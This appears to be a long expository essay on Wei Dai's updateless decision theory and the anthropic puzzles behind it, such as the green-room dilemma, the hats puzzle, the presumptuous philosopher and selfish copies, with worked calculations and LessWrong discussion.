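Dai used an example to answer the worry that an agent that never updates can't learn. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them out one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the sum, over all ten draws, of the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The order of the balls varies from run to run, and the input to S is the list of colours drawn so far.

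Suppose that the first ball is red. Runs that begin with two reds have a total weight of 1/2 × 4/9 = 2/9, and runs that begin with red and then white have 1/2 × 5/9 = 5/18. Runs that begin with white never call S with the input "red", so their scores are the same whatever S returns. S therefore has to choose the q that maximises

2/9 × log q + 5/18 × log(1 − q),

which is (2/9) / (2/9 + 5/18), or 4/9. This is also the answer that Bayesian updating gives, since four of the nine remaining balls are red. S got there without setting the weight of the other runs to zero or rescaling the rest.

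The same reasoning applies at every draw, so the best output is always the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. In the run that Dai printed, the predictions begin 0.5, 0.444 and 0.375, and the final score is about −7.98. This policy gets the same total regardless of the order in which the balls are drawn, while an agent that always predicted 0.5 would score −10.

UDT1 reproduces updating here because the runs that S ignores neither call it with the current input nor depend in any other way on its output for that input. Counterfactual mugging doesn't meet this condition. The heads program never calls S with the input "tails" in the ordinary way, but it contains a prediction of what S would return, so the agent can't ignore that program. In most everyday decisions nobody makes such predictions, so updating is a safe shortcut.

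### The puzzles behind the parts

Several features of UDT1 answer questions that Dai had been asking for years.

| Feature of UDT1 | Question it answers | When Dai raised it |
|---|---|---|
| One output answers every call to S with the same input | How should copies choose if they can't tell which copy they are? | 1997 |
| The weights of the programs never change | Why should a sleeper's probability for heads go from 1/2 to 2/3 without any news? | 1997 |
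| The agent has preferences about all the programs | What are the effects of a choice if every possible universe exists? | 1998 |
| Consciousness plays no part in the rule | Who belongs in the reference class? | 2001 |

A UDT1 agent doesn't need the probability that changed in the 1997 question. Heads has a weight of 1/2 both before and after the copying. The extra copy affects the decision because S is called one more time on heads, and the utility function determines how much that call matters. This is enough to choose a bet, but it doesn't determine how confident the sleeper should be that he is about to see a coin lying heads up.

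Dai's last example in the post was the Level IV multiverse hypothesized by the physicist Max Tegmark, in which every mathematical structure also exists physically. In UDT1, the effects of a choice in such a multiverse are the logical consequences of S returning one output instead of another. The agent tries to improve the parts of mathematics that depend on its decisions. Dai thought that this multiverse should be the default setting for a decision theory, because we can't rule out that all these structures exist, or that we care about them even if they don't.

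UDT1 also avoids the question of whether chimpanzees or computers belong in the reference class. Omega's simulation of you matters to your decision, whether or not it is conscious, because its output depends on the output of S. The agent still has to judge which other computations depend on S, and Dai had no exact rule for this either. But dependence can be partial and uncertain, so the agent does not need to draw a sharp line around who counts.

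### What led Dai to the theory

In September 2009, a month after proposing UDT, Dai wrote that puzzles and paradoxes in anthropic reasoning had originally prompted him to consider it. He was introducing an anthropic example for readers who did not find counterfactual mugging a sufficient motivation for UDT.

None of the examples in the August post, however, involves a clone, an amnesiac or the Doomsday argument. Dai presented the post as a synthesis of ideas from LessWrong, and wrote it because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish TDT soon. In a comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he said that the credit for solving counterfactual mugging without updating "really belongs to Nesov", and that his own contribution was to make the solution easier to understand.

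Other comments in the same thread support the September statement. Yudkowsky congratulated Dai on finding the key idea of TDT, and Dai replied that for him it "fell out of Tegmark's multiverse". Dai looked up his 2001 message about the oracle and found that he already had the essential idea then. He thought he had not pursued it because he was less interested in AI at the time and believed that an AI should be able to come up with such ideas by itself.

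In June 2012, Dai posted a list of twenty problems that had motivated UDT. The anthropic problems come first, but the list also includes Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, and the problem of reasoning about universes that no computer could simulate. Dai had been working on the last of these shortly before the theory appeared. In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, posted on 28 May, Dai (2009) asked how an AI should deal with uncertainty if it can't use the universal distribution as its prior. The absent-minded driver is on the list too, although his dated posts give little sign that it helped lead him to the theory.

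All of this testimony is retrospective, and a list made three years later can't show how much each problem contributed. The mailing-list archives are better evidence because Dai wrote those messages before the theory existed. In them, eight years before Nesov published counterfactual mugging, he chooses for all his copies at once and counts the consequences in every possible world. He reached both ideas while trying to avoid the problem of reference classes, so the claim that anthropic puzzles led him to these parts of UDT is well supported.

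The case that anthropic puzzles motivated the theory is weaker for updatelessness, the feature that gave it its name. The oracle of 2001 already behaved as if it did not update, but Nesov made this a general principle, using a puzzle in which the agent knows exactly who and where it is. Both lines of thought appear in the thread about the vaccine buttons, where Dai brought a question about copies and Nesov answered with his view about strategies.

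Other people found the principle without Dai's puzzles. Gary Drescher commented that his book *Good and Real* had defended it with a version of Newcomb's problem. He argued that an agent should give up the $1,000 even after learning that the large box is empty, because the agent should still use the probabilities it had at the start. Another commenter said that he and a colleague had noticed the principle about four months before Nesov posted it, but had not thought it important enough to write up.

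Yudkowsky suspected that anyone who expected to face counterfactual muggings would have to accept Dai's theory. But he thought accepting it meant either adopting SIA or giving up anthropic reasoning entirely, which he called "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards".

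## The green-room dilemma as an argument against updating

In September 2009 Yudkowsky published an argument for giving up anthropic reasoning, a step he had been unwilling to take a month earlier. His LessWrong post, "Outlawing Anthropics: An Updateless Dilemma", describes a bet that looks good to every copy of you who is asked about it, although beforehand you would want them all to refuse.

### Eighteen green rooms or two

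While you sleep, an experimenter looks up a binary digit of pi that you don't know and makes 20 copies of you. If the digit is 1, which Yudkowsky calls heads, he puts 18 copies in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it is 0, or tails, he puts 2 in green rooms and 18 in red rooms. He then asks every copy in a green room whether he should pay $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room, and he does so only if they all say yes. You care about all the copies equally, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility.

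If the answer is yes, the copies together gain 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12 on heads, and on tails they lose 18 × $3 − 2 × $1 = $52. Before you go to sleep, heads and tails are equally likely, so a policy of saying yes in green rooms is worth

0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20.

Then you wake in a green room. Nine tenths of the copies do so on heads and only one tenth on tails, so you raise the probability of heads to 90%. Saying yes now seems to be worth

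0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = +$5.60.

The dilemma was a problem for Yudkowsky's own theory, TDT. A TDT agent chooses as though it controlled every copy's answer, but it also updates on the colour of the room, so it says yes. A UDT1 agent says no. The world programs for heads and tails both call the agent with the input "green", and each keeps its weight of 1/2, so answering yes has an expected payoff of −$20 and answering no has an expected payoff of 0.

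Yudkowsky first suspected that the +$5.60 counted something twice, because heads both makes you more likely to be in a green room and puts more companions there whose gains you value. He then found a version in which the agent wants only paperclips, so companions' gains don't matter. If all the copies in green rooms say yes, the experimenter makes one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. If they disagree, the experimenter destroys five. Before updating, saying yes is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 paperclip. After updating, it seems to be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6.

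The argument has five steps:

1. A copy who wakes in a green room should raise the probability of heads from 50% to 90%.
2. The copy wants what you wanted beforehand, whether that is money for all the copies or paperclips.
3. The copies in green rooms will all answer alike, so each should compare what happens if they all say yes with what happens if they all say no.
4. Each copy therefore says yes, although you wanted them all to say no. This is dynamic inconsistency.
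5. An agent that could rewrite itself beforehand would stop itself from updating on anthropic evidence.

Yudkowsky found this kind of argument compelling but disliked its conclusions. Some cosmological theories imply that random fluctuations produce far more brains with your memories, called Boltzmann brains, than evolution does. Yudkowsky asked whether any form of inference could reject the conclusion that he was a Boltzmann brain without reasoning about subjectivity. Dai answered that an AI running UDT would never conclude that it was or wasn't one, because it makes its decision in both kinds of brain. It would conclude only that most of the value it can create is near the ordinary brains.

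### Marbles in place of copies

A commenter called Psy-Kosh asked how this was an anthropic situation at all. Suppose twenty different people meet and agree on a strategy. One bucket holds 18 green marbles and 2 red ones, another holds 2 green and 18 red, and the digit of pi determines which bucket they use. Each person takes one marble from it and looks at it privately. Everyone with a green marble then answers the experimenter's question, with the same payments as before.

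Someone who draws a green marble should think it 90% likely that the bucket is mostly green. But if everyone with a green marble says yes, the group loses $20 on average. Yudkowsky called this "an extremely good point" and added a note about it to his post.

The marble version also lacks the predictable change in belief that made anthropic updating look suspicious. In Dai's copying puzzle, the sleeper knows at bedtime that his probability for heads will rise. Each person at the bucket is equally likely to move to 90% or to 10%, which averages to 50%. Nobody can predict which way her belief will move, so hers is an ordinary update on evidence.

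Psy-Kosh concluded that if the argument worked, it counted against Bayesian updating in general. Dai agreed, and told the economist Robin Hanson, who had joined the thread, that he and others were blaming all Bayesian updating and that anthropic reasoning was just one application of it.

But people who ignored their marbles would do badly in other bets. Suppose that everyone with a green marble gets a separate bet, which wins $1 if the bucket is mostly green and loses $3 if it is mostly red. If they all accept, the group gains 0.5 × $18 − 0.5 × $6 = $6 on average. Someone who puts the probability of a mostly green bucket at 90% expects to gain 60 cents from her own bet, so she accepts it. At 50% she would expect to lose $1 and would refuse. An agent rewriting itself beforehand would not want to use 50% for every bet, so the fifth step goes too far. It would want a rule that refuses the joint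 bet and accepts the separate ones.

The joint bet is also harmless if the experimenter picks one of the twenty people at random and asks her only if her marble is green. The policy of saying yes is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 × $12 − 0.5 × 0.1 × $52 = $2.80. This agrees with the updated figure of $5.60, because the person picked has a green marble half the time. In Yudkowsky's version, somebody with a green marble always gets asked. More people answer if the coin lands heads, but their answers still settle only one bet.

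The LessWrong post *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (Ape in the coat, 2023) tries to remove the conflict by using two probabilities. "I see green" is evidence for heads, so you should use 90% if you are guessing the coin for a personal prize. "Someone who decides sees green" is true whichever way the coin lands, so you should use 50% for the joint bet. This gives the right choice in both bets. However, if you have a green marble, you know more than that someone has one. Leaving out part of your evidence because of how the bet works already goes some way towards choosing as UDT does.

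### A share of the outcome

Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky in conversation that the copies should divide the responsibility. On heads, each copy in a green room is responsible for 1/18 of a paperclip made. On tails, each is responsible for half of the three destroyed. The value of saying yes is then

0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10,

so a copy who updates to 90% still refuses.

Updating multiplies the weight of each outcome by the number of copies in green rooms, and dividing the responsibility among those copies cancels this. The result always has the same sign as the value calculated before updating, but it is a tenth of the size because an average of ten copies wake in green rooms. The same correction worked for the 91 copies in Dai's 2007 die example.

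| Value of saying yes | Beforehand | After updating, with full credit | After updating, with divided credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bet for money | −$20 | +$5.60 | −$2 |
| Joint bet for paperclips | −1 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Separate $1 and $3 bets | +$6 | +$0.60 | +$0.60 (nobody shares a bet) |

Yudkowsky's first reaction to the suggestion was "Ewwww". One reason to find it artificial is that if the copies are certain to answer alike, a whole paperclip depends on what each of them says, so it is hard to see why a copy should count only an eighteenth of it. Someone who accepts the third step of the argument has no obvious reason to divide the paperclip in this way.

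The fraction makes more sense after a small change to the rules. Suppose the experimenter picks one person with a green marble at random and follows only her answer. If everyone with a green marble would answer alike, the outcome is the same. But her chance of being picked is 1/18 if the bucket is mostly green and 1/2 if it is mostly red. Given that she is picked, the 9 to 1 odds for the mostly green bucket become even, and saying yes is again worth −$20. So she refuses after updating on both her marble and being picked.

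### The hats

Philosophers had published a similar puzzle before 2009. In *Four brides for twelve brothers*, Bovens (2006) described how to make a Dutch book against a group of fully rational people, and credited the idea to a 2001 e-mail exchange with Wlodek Rabinowicz. Their joint paper gives a version in which three players each put on a black or white hat in the dark, with each colour decided by a fair coin. The chance that the hats are not all the same colour is 3/4, so the players are willing to pay $3 for a bet that returns $4 if they are not. When the light goes on, each player sees the other two hats but not her own. At least one player must see two hats of the same colour, and for her the chance falls to 1/2. A bookie now offers to buy the same kind of bet for $2. If she sells him one, the two bets cancel and the group has lost $1 for certain.

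Bovens and Rabinowicz (2010), in *The puzzle of the hats*, argued that players who want the group to do well should refuse to sell, although their credence of 1/2 is correct. Suppose they all plan to sell whenever they see two matching hats. If all three hats match, the other two players will also offer to sell, so the group loses nothing if one player doesn't offer. If her own hat is different, she is the only one who would offer, and not offering saves the group $2. Bovens and Rabinowicz concluded that the odds at which a rational person bets can differ from her degree of belief.

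The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disagreed with this conclusion in a blog post, also called *The puzzle of the hats*. He pointed out that the bookie buys only one bet, so a player who offers to sell may not be chosen. She is certain to be chosen if her hat is different, but has only a 1/3 chance if all the hats match. The expected value of offering is therefore ½ × (−$2) + ½ × ⅓ × $2, a loss of about 67 cents, so a player who updates in the ordinary way would not offer. A reader compared this to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the value.

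Bovens and Rabinowicz also considered what happens if the bookie raises his price to $2.67. Each player then wants to sell if nobody else would, but wants to stay out if everyone else would. If they can't talk beforehand, each should offer to sell with a probability of about 0.29 on seeing matching hats. This earns the group about 14 cents on average from the second bet, whereas always offering loses 33 cents. So by updating and reasoning about each other, the players arrive at the best policy they could have chosen in the dark if all three had to follow the same one.

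Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011) argue in *Bets on hats* that the mistake is to read probabilities directly off bets. In the dark, the group knows that someone will soon give a probability of 1/2 to a proposition that everyone now gives 3/4. They describe this as a violation of a "Group-Reflection Principle", which they find counter-intuitive unless it is restricted. A person who can foresee her own change of mind needs to explain it, but a group needs no such explanation when it can foresee that one of its members will receive misleading evidence.

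Strategic reasoning doesn't always stop people who update from saying yes, though. If the twenty people with marbles choose independently, each can ask what her own answer would change. Suppose she expects everyone else with a green marble to say no, apart from a 1% chance that each says yes by mistake. Her answer matters only if all the others say yes. The chance of that is 1 in 100 if there is one other green marble, but 1 in 10³⁴ if there are seventeen. She should therefore assume that the bucket is mostly red, and refuse. But if she thinks each of the others has a 99% chance of saying yes, her answer probably matters in both cases, and yes looks good again. Everyone saying no and everyone saying yes are both stable, as with the televisions and the stereo in Dai's 2002 game, although everyone saying yes loses $20 on average.

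### Whether the update is to blame

Hanson thought Yudkowsky had made "a huge leap" in blaming anthropic updating. He wrote that game theory has many ordinary examples of choices that are inconsistent over time, and asked whether the usual ways of resolving them would work here. His objection has some support, since Bovens and Rabinowicz used the usual tools to resolve the hats puzzle, which is a similar case.

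Dai replied that UDT seemed to resolve every inconsistency involving only one agent, but that how UDT agents behave in games with several players was still an open problem. Hanson answered that the ordinary inconsistencies in game theory all involve several agents, and he found it odd to claim a solution for everything except those. In his example, which resembles Alice's threat of revenge against Bob, A decides whether to cheat B, and B then decides whether to punish A, which would also hurt B. Dai explained that, under UDT, the inconsistency comes from B treating the cheating as a settled fact. If A can predict B, then B's disposition to punish makes A less likely to cheat.

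But Dai saw that A could reason in the same way and decide to cheat whatever B does, expecting B to foresee this and see no point in punishing. UDT removes the inconsistency here by treating sequential moves as simultaneous, which leaves more possible outcomes to choose between. Dai said he and others were still trying to work out what to do about that. Hanson's doubt was therefore reasonable for separate people with different aims, but the agents in the green rooms are copies with the same aim, and UDT does give them a single answer.

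Katja Grace, who was writing about anthropic reasoning at the time, made a narrower objection. She said the dilemma is an argument against *voting* according to your updated probability when a selection effect determines who votes. It applies to marbles as much as to copies, so it has little to do with SIA, which is about whether to update on your own existence. Twenty copies exist whichever way the digit turns out, so SIA favours neither outcome until you see the colour of your room, and then it gives 90%. SSA gives the same probability if the reference class is all twenty copies. This supports her objection, because the dilemma can't then count against one rule and in favour of the other.

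Without the red rooms, SIA and SSA would disagree. Suppose that 18 copies exist on heads and 2 on tails, all in green rooms, and the experimenter offers them the joint bet for paperclips. SIA gives heads a probability of 90%, while SSA gives 50%. A copy who uses SSA refuses the bet, as you would want beforehand, and a copy who uses SIA and takes full credit accepts it. But if each copy gets a separate paperclip bet, SIA leads to the better choice and SSA to the worse one. The experimenter can make either rule lead to the worse choice by changing the number of bets, as the researchers could with Sleeping Beauty's tickets.

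A defender of updating can also deny that bets are the right test. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a later post, argues that SIA is independently justified as a rule about belief, so a conflict with some decision theory is no reason to reject it. Yudkowsky did not think the dilemma settled what to believe. He granted that UDT could handle the problem and TDT could not, but he had not yet adopted UDT, partly because it gives no guidance about belief and so leaves the anthropic questions open.

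The dilemma is a good argument against combining three steps: updating, assuming that all your copies will answer alike, and taking full credit for the outcome. Someone who drops any one of these can refuse the bet. UDT drops the updating, and its advantage is that one calculation covers both joint and separate bets. An updater has to work out how many others share each bet and divide the credit accordingly. Nesov thought this advantage was easy to get, because UDT only restates the requirement that you act as you would have wanted beforehand.

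Counterfactual mugging is a harder problem for updaters than the green-room dilemma. A copy in a green room still gives tails a probability of 10%, so he can recover the right choice by changing how much credit he takes for the outcome under heads and under tails. Someone who has seen Omega's coin land tails has ruled out heads, so changing how much credit he takes can't help him.

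## The presumptuous philosopher and the turn from probabilities to values

The green-room dilemma can't test whether SIA is right to favour hypotheses with more observers, because the number of copies in it is fixed. Bostrom had devised the presumptuous philosopher case against that part of SIA. On 3 September 2009 Dai posted an analysis of the case using UDT, and concluded that anthropic questions about probability are really questions about what you value.

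### A trillion to one

In Bostrom's story it is the year 2100, and physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, T1 and T2. Both imply that the universe is finite, but T1 implies that it contains a trillion trillion observers, and T2 a trillion times as many. Nothing in physics so far favours either theory. The physicists are about to do a simple experiment that will rule one of them out, when a philosopher tells them not to bother because she can already show that T2 is about a trillion times more likely.

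The presumptuous philosopher reasons by the self-indication assumption (SIA). She gives each of the two theories a prior probability of 1/2, then multiplies that probability by the number of observers in that theory who could be her. Bostrom thought the Nobel committee would hesitate to give her the prize, and he counted this against SIA.

But thirders reason in the same way about Sleeping Beauty. Suppose the researchers wake her once if a fair coin lands heads and a trillion times if it lands tails. A thirder who wakes is almost certain of tails. The LessWrong post *the unpresumptuous philosopher* calls this virtually identical to the philosopher's position, and adds that halfers have a similar problem. If Beauty learns that this is her first waking, a thirder returns to a probability of 1/2 for heads, while a halfer, who was already at 1/2, becomes almost certain of heads.

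Some of Dai's readers thought the philosopher was right. One pointed out that the known universe has kept getting bigger, so anyone who always predicted a bigger one would have done well. Another replied that the steady-state theory, which was rejected in favor of the Big Bang theory, implied a larger universe. Even a perfect record would only weakly support SIA, because it might only mean that people tend to underestimate the size of the universe.

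### The dollar and the power plant

Dai turned the story into a decision problem. The experiment costs one dollar. If the physicists skip it and assume T2, someone will build a power plant based on T2, and if T1 is true, the plant will blow up and kill a person. The agent's decision algorithm, S, makes this choice about a trillion times more often in T2 worlds than in T1 worlds, with a separate dollar and a separate plant at stake each time.

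In UDT1 the world programs in which T1 holds have a total weight of 1/2, and so do those in which T2 holds. Say that S makes the choice n times if T1 is true and 10¹² × n times if T2 is true, and that a life is worth L dollars. Under T1, skipping the experiment saves n dollars and costs n lives. Under T2, it saves 10¹² × n dollars and costs nothing. For an agent that adds up these gains and losses, skipping is worth

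½ × n(1 − L) + ½ × 10¹² × n = ½ × n × (10¹² + 1 − L).

So the UDT1 agent skips the experiment if a life is worth less than about a trillion dollars. Someone who updates by SIA and considers only her own dollar and her own plant reaches the same answer. She gives T1 a probability of 1/(10¹² + 1), so skipping is worth 1 − L/(10¹² + 1) to her, which is positive for the same values of L. The UDT1 agent keeps the probability of T1 at 1/2, and the factor of a trillion enters its calculation through the amount at stake.

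An agent that cares about the *average* result per choice gets a different answer. For this agent, skipping is worth ½ × (1 − L) + ½ × 1 = 1 − L/2, so it pays for the experiment if a life is worth more than two dollars. Someone who gives each theory a probability of 1/2 would choose the same way.

Dai compared the problem to a puzzle of Yudkowsky's, which asks whether it is worse to torture one person or to let an enormous number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. Skipping the experiment saves a trillion people a dollar each for every person it kills. The comparison raises a difficulty unrelated to anthropics, since many people think that no number of small losses adds up to a death. A commenter suggested using dust specks for both outcomes, so that the choice depends only on whether an agent adds up the harms or averages them. Everyone would choose between getting one speck if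 the large theory is true and getting a hundred if the small one is. An agent that adds prefers a hundred each in the small world, because the large world has a trillion times as many people, while an agent that averages prefers one each in the large world.

### Beliefs adjusted to morals, or morals to beliefs

Dai's general conclusion was that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". He saw three ways to use this:

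1. If you have strong intuitions about what to believe but weak ones about morality, you can adjust your morality to fit.
2. If your moral intuitions are the stronger ones, you can adjust your beliefs to fit those.
3. You might decide that beliefs and morals shouldn't depend on each other so closely, and that the whole approach is a mistake.

Dai had gone back and forth between the first two. He had argued for valuing individuals less when they take more information to specify, which makes morality follow a rule about belief, as in UDASSA. He had also argued that the choice of a prior may be more or less arbitrary, because he doubted that morality is objective. He was unsure of the answer but thought this was the right track.

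In a later comment, Dai used the idea to explain why people disagree about SIA. Suppose everyone in both kinds of universe is offered a bet that wins $1 if T2 is true and loses $1 if T1 is true. Accepting it amounts to moving money from people in T1 worlds to people in T2 worlds. If you care about total welfare, you accept, since there are far more winners than losers. If you care about average welfare, you are indifferent. Dai said that most people have both moral intuitions, depending on the example, which would explain why SIA seems right to them in some cases and wrong in others. This is a plausible guess, but he had no evidence that people's answers about probability vary with their views about welfare, and people who argue about Sleeping Beauty rarely mention welfare.

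In another comment he said that before settling on UDT he had tried ruling out every hypothesis that doesn't predict your existence and changing nothing else. This rule still leads to the philosopher's conclusion, although it seems to leave T1 and T2 equally likely. Each theory covers many hypotheses, one for every way the universe might have started, and a universe with a trillion times more observers is much more likely to contain someone with exactly your memories. The rule therefore eliminates far more of T1's hypotheses than T2's.

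The conversion doesn't make hard cases easier. A reader imagined an endless list of theories in which the nth has a prior probability of 1/2ⁿ and a trillion to the power n observers. SIA gives no usable probabilities because prior times population grows without limit. A UDT agent that adds up everyone's dollars has the same problem with its expected utility. One reader took this as some support for his habit of measuring utility as a fraction of the observers in each universe, which avoids the problem.

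### Preferences that nobody has specified

A commenter on Dai's post thought that UDT doesn't answer any of these questions. In his view, it corrects some mistakes in ordinary decision theory and then "pushes the buck to unspecified 'preference'". The LessWrong post *Subjective anticipation as a decision process* makes a similar complaint in more detail. You probably have preferences about your own future, such as wanting a high chance of chocolate, but to use UDT you need preferences about the future of the whole universe. For example, you have to decide whether an extra copy of you who gets slightly worse chocolate makes you better off, worse off or neither. The post grants that UDT is a solid advance, but finds it ironic that Dai invented it to understand anthropic reasoning, since it "mostly pushes the problem under the rug".

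Dai replied that he had never hidden this, and that the link between beliefs and preferences is informative because a strong argument for or against SIA can teach you something about your preferences. For example, another commenter pointed out that accepting SIA and maximising expected utility commits you to taking what is, before you take your own existence into account, a 50% risk of killing someone to save a dollar, so if you can't accept that, you have to change something.

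This reply only partly succeeds, because the link rules out some combinations of views but leaves at least two consistent ones, and Dai had no argument for choosing among them. The link also depends on the number of separate stakes, as in the green-room dilemma. If each universe has only one dollar and one power plant, no matter how many people make the choice, the factor of a trillion disappears even for an agent that adds everything up.

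Preferences aren't completely free in UDT, though. One reader said he didn't care about possible worlds other than the real one, so he might as well update on his existence. Dai answered with counterfactual mugging. If you expect to meet Omega, you will want your future self to care about what happens if the coin lands the other way, because that makes you better off now. So someone who cares only about the world he turns out to be in will want to change that preference beforehand.

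### What a copied person will see

In the comments on *Subjective anticipation as a decision process*, its author could not accept that these questions have no definite answers. He argued that if you take part in many copying experiments, you will see each result with some frequency. Those frequencies might depend on the thickness of the silicon in the computers that run the copies, or only on the programs, but he thought they surely don't depend on your values. One reader answered that an outside observer can already say which copies will remember which frequencies, and asked what experiment could reveal anything more.

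Dai doubted that the frequencies matter to a decision. In his example, each round starts with one person, A. The experimenter makes two copies, B and C, and asks all three to guess whether they are A. He then tells them who they are, makes one more copy of each, and gives a cake to the new copy of anyone who guessed correctly. Finally, he deletes everyone except the original A. The survivor remembers having been A every time, yet "not A" is the better guess because it wins two cakes per round instead of one.

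The post's author called this cheating, because Dai had deleted the people whose experiences would have changed the frequency. Among everyone who learns who they are, only a third are A, which fits the better guess. Like his 1997 objection to Finney, Dai's example works only against a count of survivors. The author also made an argument that the cake example doesn't address. If every quantum outcome happens, a coin toss may split observers too, yet we see steady frequencies instead of chaos. He wanted an explanation for this, which a rule for choosing bets doesn't provide.

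*UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* (2018) tries to bring the frequencies back into UDT. Suppose an event has odds of 1 to 10. If it happens, there will be 100 copies of you; if not, you stay as you are. You can choose a dollar for each copy if the event happens, or a dollar for yourself if it doesn't. SIA multiplies the event's weight by 100, which raises its odds to 10 to 1, while SSA leaves them at 1 to 10. The game is repeated, and everyone who comes out of a round remembers it and plays the next.

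Now take a UDT agent that distributes half its concern among its future copies in proportion to their SIA probabilities and half in proportion to their SSA probabilities. In the first round it is indifferent, since each choice scores 10/11 on one rule and 1/11 on the other. Before the second round, consider the copies who remember that the event happened. They have 10/11 of the SIA weight and 1/11 of the SSA weight. For them, leaving out a factor of 1/2 common to both choices, the scores are:

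- a dollar if the event happens again: 10/11 × 10/11 + 1/11 × 1/11 = 101/121
- a dollar if it doesn't: 10/11 × 1/11 + 1/11 × 10/11 = 20/121

So they bet on the event at about five to one. A copy who remembers that nothing happened bets against it at the same odds. After five rounds with copying and three without, the odds in favour of SIA are 100 to 1. Each copy acts as if it had started undecided between the two rules and learned from experience, although the agent's preferences have not changed.

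The post's author hoped that the history of the Earth's population might already favour one rule. But commenters found reasons to doubt that the copies are learning a fact. One pointed out that by choosing different weights for the copies, you can make the agent imitate almost any pattern of updating, including patterns that violate Bayes' theorem, so the apparent learning was already in the preferences. Another predicted that if many people played, most of the players would end up believing SIA, but most descendants of most of the original people would believe SSA. Both groups will exist whichever rule you accept, so finding yourself in one of them can't favour either rule unless you also assume which group you should have expected to be in. The objection about experience therefore still stands.

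### Wanting things for oneself

Adding and averaging are both ways of caring about everyone. But many people care mostly about themselves, and UDT has trouble with them for the same reason as the oracle of 2001: in a world with two copies of me, "my money" doesn't refer to a single sum.

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory*, proposed a formal theory for making decisions without first calculating anthropic probabilities, and showed that the right decision depends on whether agents are selfish or altruistic. In his version of Sleeping Beauty for selfish agents, a machine creates one woman in Room 1 on heads, and two identical women in Rooms 1 and 2 on tails. Each can buy a ticket that pays $1 on tails. A selfish woman who buys a ticket for x dollars gains 1 − x dollars on tails and loses x on heads. A woman who cares about the women's average gain faces the same payoffs, so Armstrong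 argued that both should pay up to $0.50.

Dai asked what she should pay for a ticket that returns $1 on *heads* if she is told that she is in Room 1. Armstrong's method seemed to give $0.50 again, and Dai objected that the two prices can't both be right. Before she knows her room, she can plan to pay x dollars if she turns out to be in Room 1. On heads she will certainly be there and gain 1 − x. On tails she has only an even chance of being there and losing x. The plan is worth ½ × (1 − x) − ¼ × x, which is positive for any price below 2/3 of a dollar. Once she knows she is in Room 1, she can no longer be in the other room, and the price falls to $0.50.

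A bookmaker can take advantage of this. He charges her 2 cents for an agreement that she will buy the heads ticket for 60 cents if she is in Room 1. She values the agreement at 5 cents, so she accepts. If she then learns she is in Room 1, she buys the ticket but now values it at only 50 cents, so she sells it back to him for 52. She loses 10 cents in Room 1 or 2 cents in Room 2, whichever way the coin landed.

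Armstrong accepted that such an agent has a problem with commitments, and explained that telling her the room number changes what she wants as well as what she knows. She cared equally about the women in both rooms when she might have been either, but once she knows the number she cares about only one.

Dai's second example involves no copies. An experimenter tosses a coin in front of none of 100 people, then truthfully tells 99 of them how it landed and tells the other the opposite. You hear "heads". Intuitively, you should pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. But if a selfish person should act as if she were averaging over everyone she might be, she has to average over the people who heard "heads". At a ticket price of x dollars, their average gain is 1 − x if the coin landed heads, and their average loss is x if it landed tails, so she should pay only 50 cents. Armstrong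 replied that averaging over all 100 people gives the right price. It does, but the result then depends on which people are included in the average, a problem much like the old one of choosing a reference class.

Dai thought that UDASSA, which he had given up in 2007, was a better place to look for an account of selfishness. Dai (2011), in *Where do selfish values come from?*, considered three ways to build a selfish agent:

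| Design | What it cares about | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its own perceptions | It refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, so it would want to change itself |
| 2 | A particular individual, described in detail when someone creates the agent | Human beings aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains |
| 3 | Everyone at first, then only those who have made the same observations as itself | The same as design 1 |

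A simpler example in the comments shows why the first design is unstable. You are about to be copied, and one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for himself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, you might become either one, so you want him to choose the two units, but afterward he takes the one unit for himself.

Dai thought that people might belong to the first or third type, or might have started that way and changed into the second. An AI of the third type would keep its current values and stop them from changing again. A person might instead decide that the earlier changes were a mistake and return to the values he had before them. If he returns to the values he had before his first observation, he is no longer selfish. Dai didn't know which course to recommend, and thought that selfishness might raise as many philosophical problems as altruism.

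One reader answered that a person doesn't need a detailed description of himself to care about himself. He can care about whoever is in "this body", just as a number in a computer's memory can refer to a position in a file on the same computer. But the reader added that the number would refer to different data if you moved it to another computer. Copying a person similarly changes whom "this body" refers to, so each copy ends up caring about himself and their interests conflict.

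Armstrong later decided that selfishness only partly describes a set of values. It determines what you want when you have a single future, but you can extend it to copies in more than one way. Suppose the two people the machine creates on tails are Jack and Roger, and on heads it creates one of them at random. If Jack doesn't care about worlds without him, a tails ticket that costs x is worth ½ × (1 − x) − ¼ × x to him, and he pays up to 2/3. If he regards whoever exists on heads as himself, the ticket is worth ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x, and he pays up to 1/2. Both attitudes are selfish in the ordinary sense. This explains why selfishness gives no single answer, but selfish people still face the same choice as altruists, between betting like a halfer and betting like a thirder.

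### Beliefs apart from bets

In *SIA > SSA, part 4*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) took the third of Dai's ways and defended SIA as a rule about belief. He did not accept the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion, but thought that people should stay open to accepting it. He compared it to the repugnant conclusion in population ethics, that a large enough number of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Both conclusions are hard to believe, but both follow from simple theories, and the alternatives may be worse. He credited Katja Grace with noticing that SIA and the theory that adds up welfare both give importance to possible people. Dai's calculation makes the likeness exact for separate bets, since adding up welfare and using SIA give the same odds.

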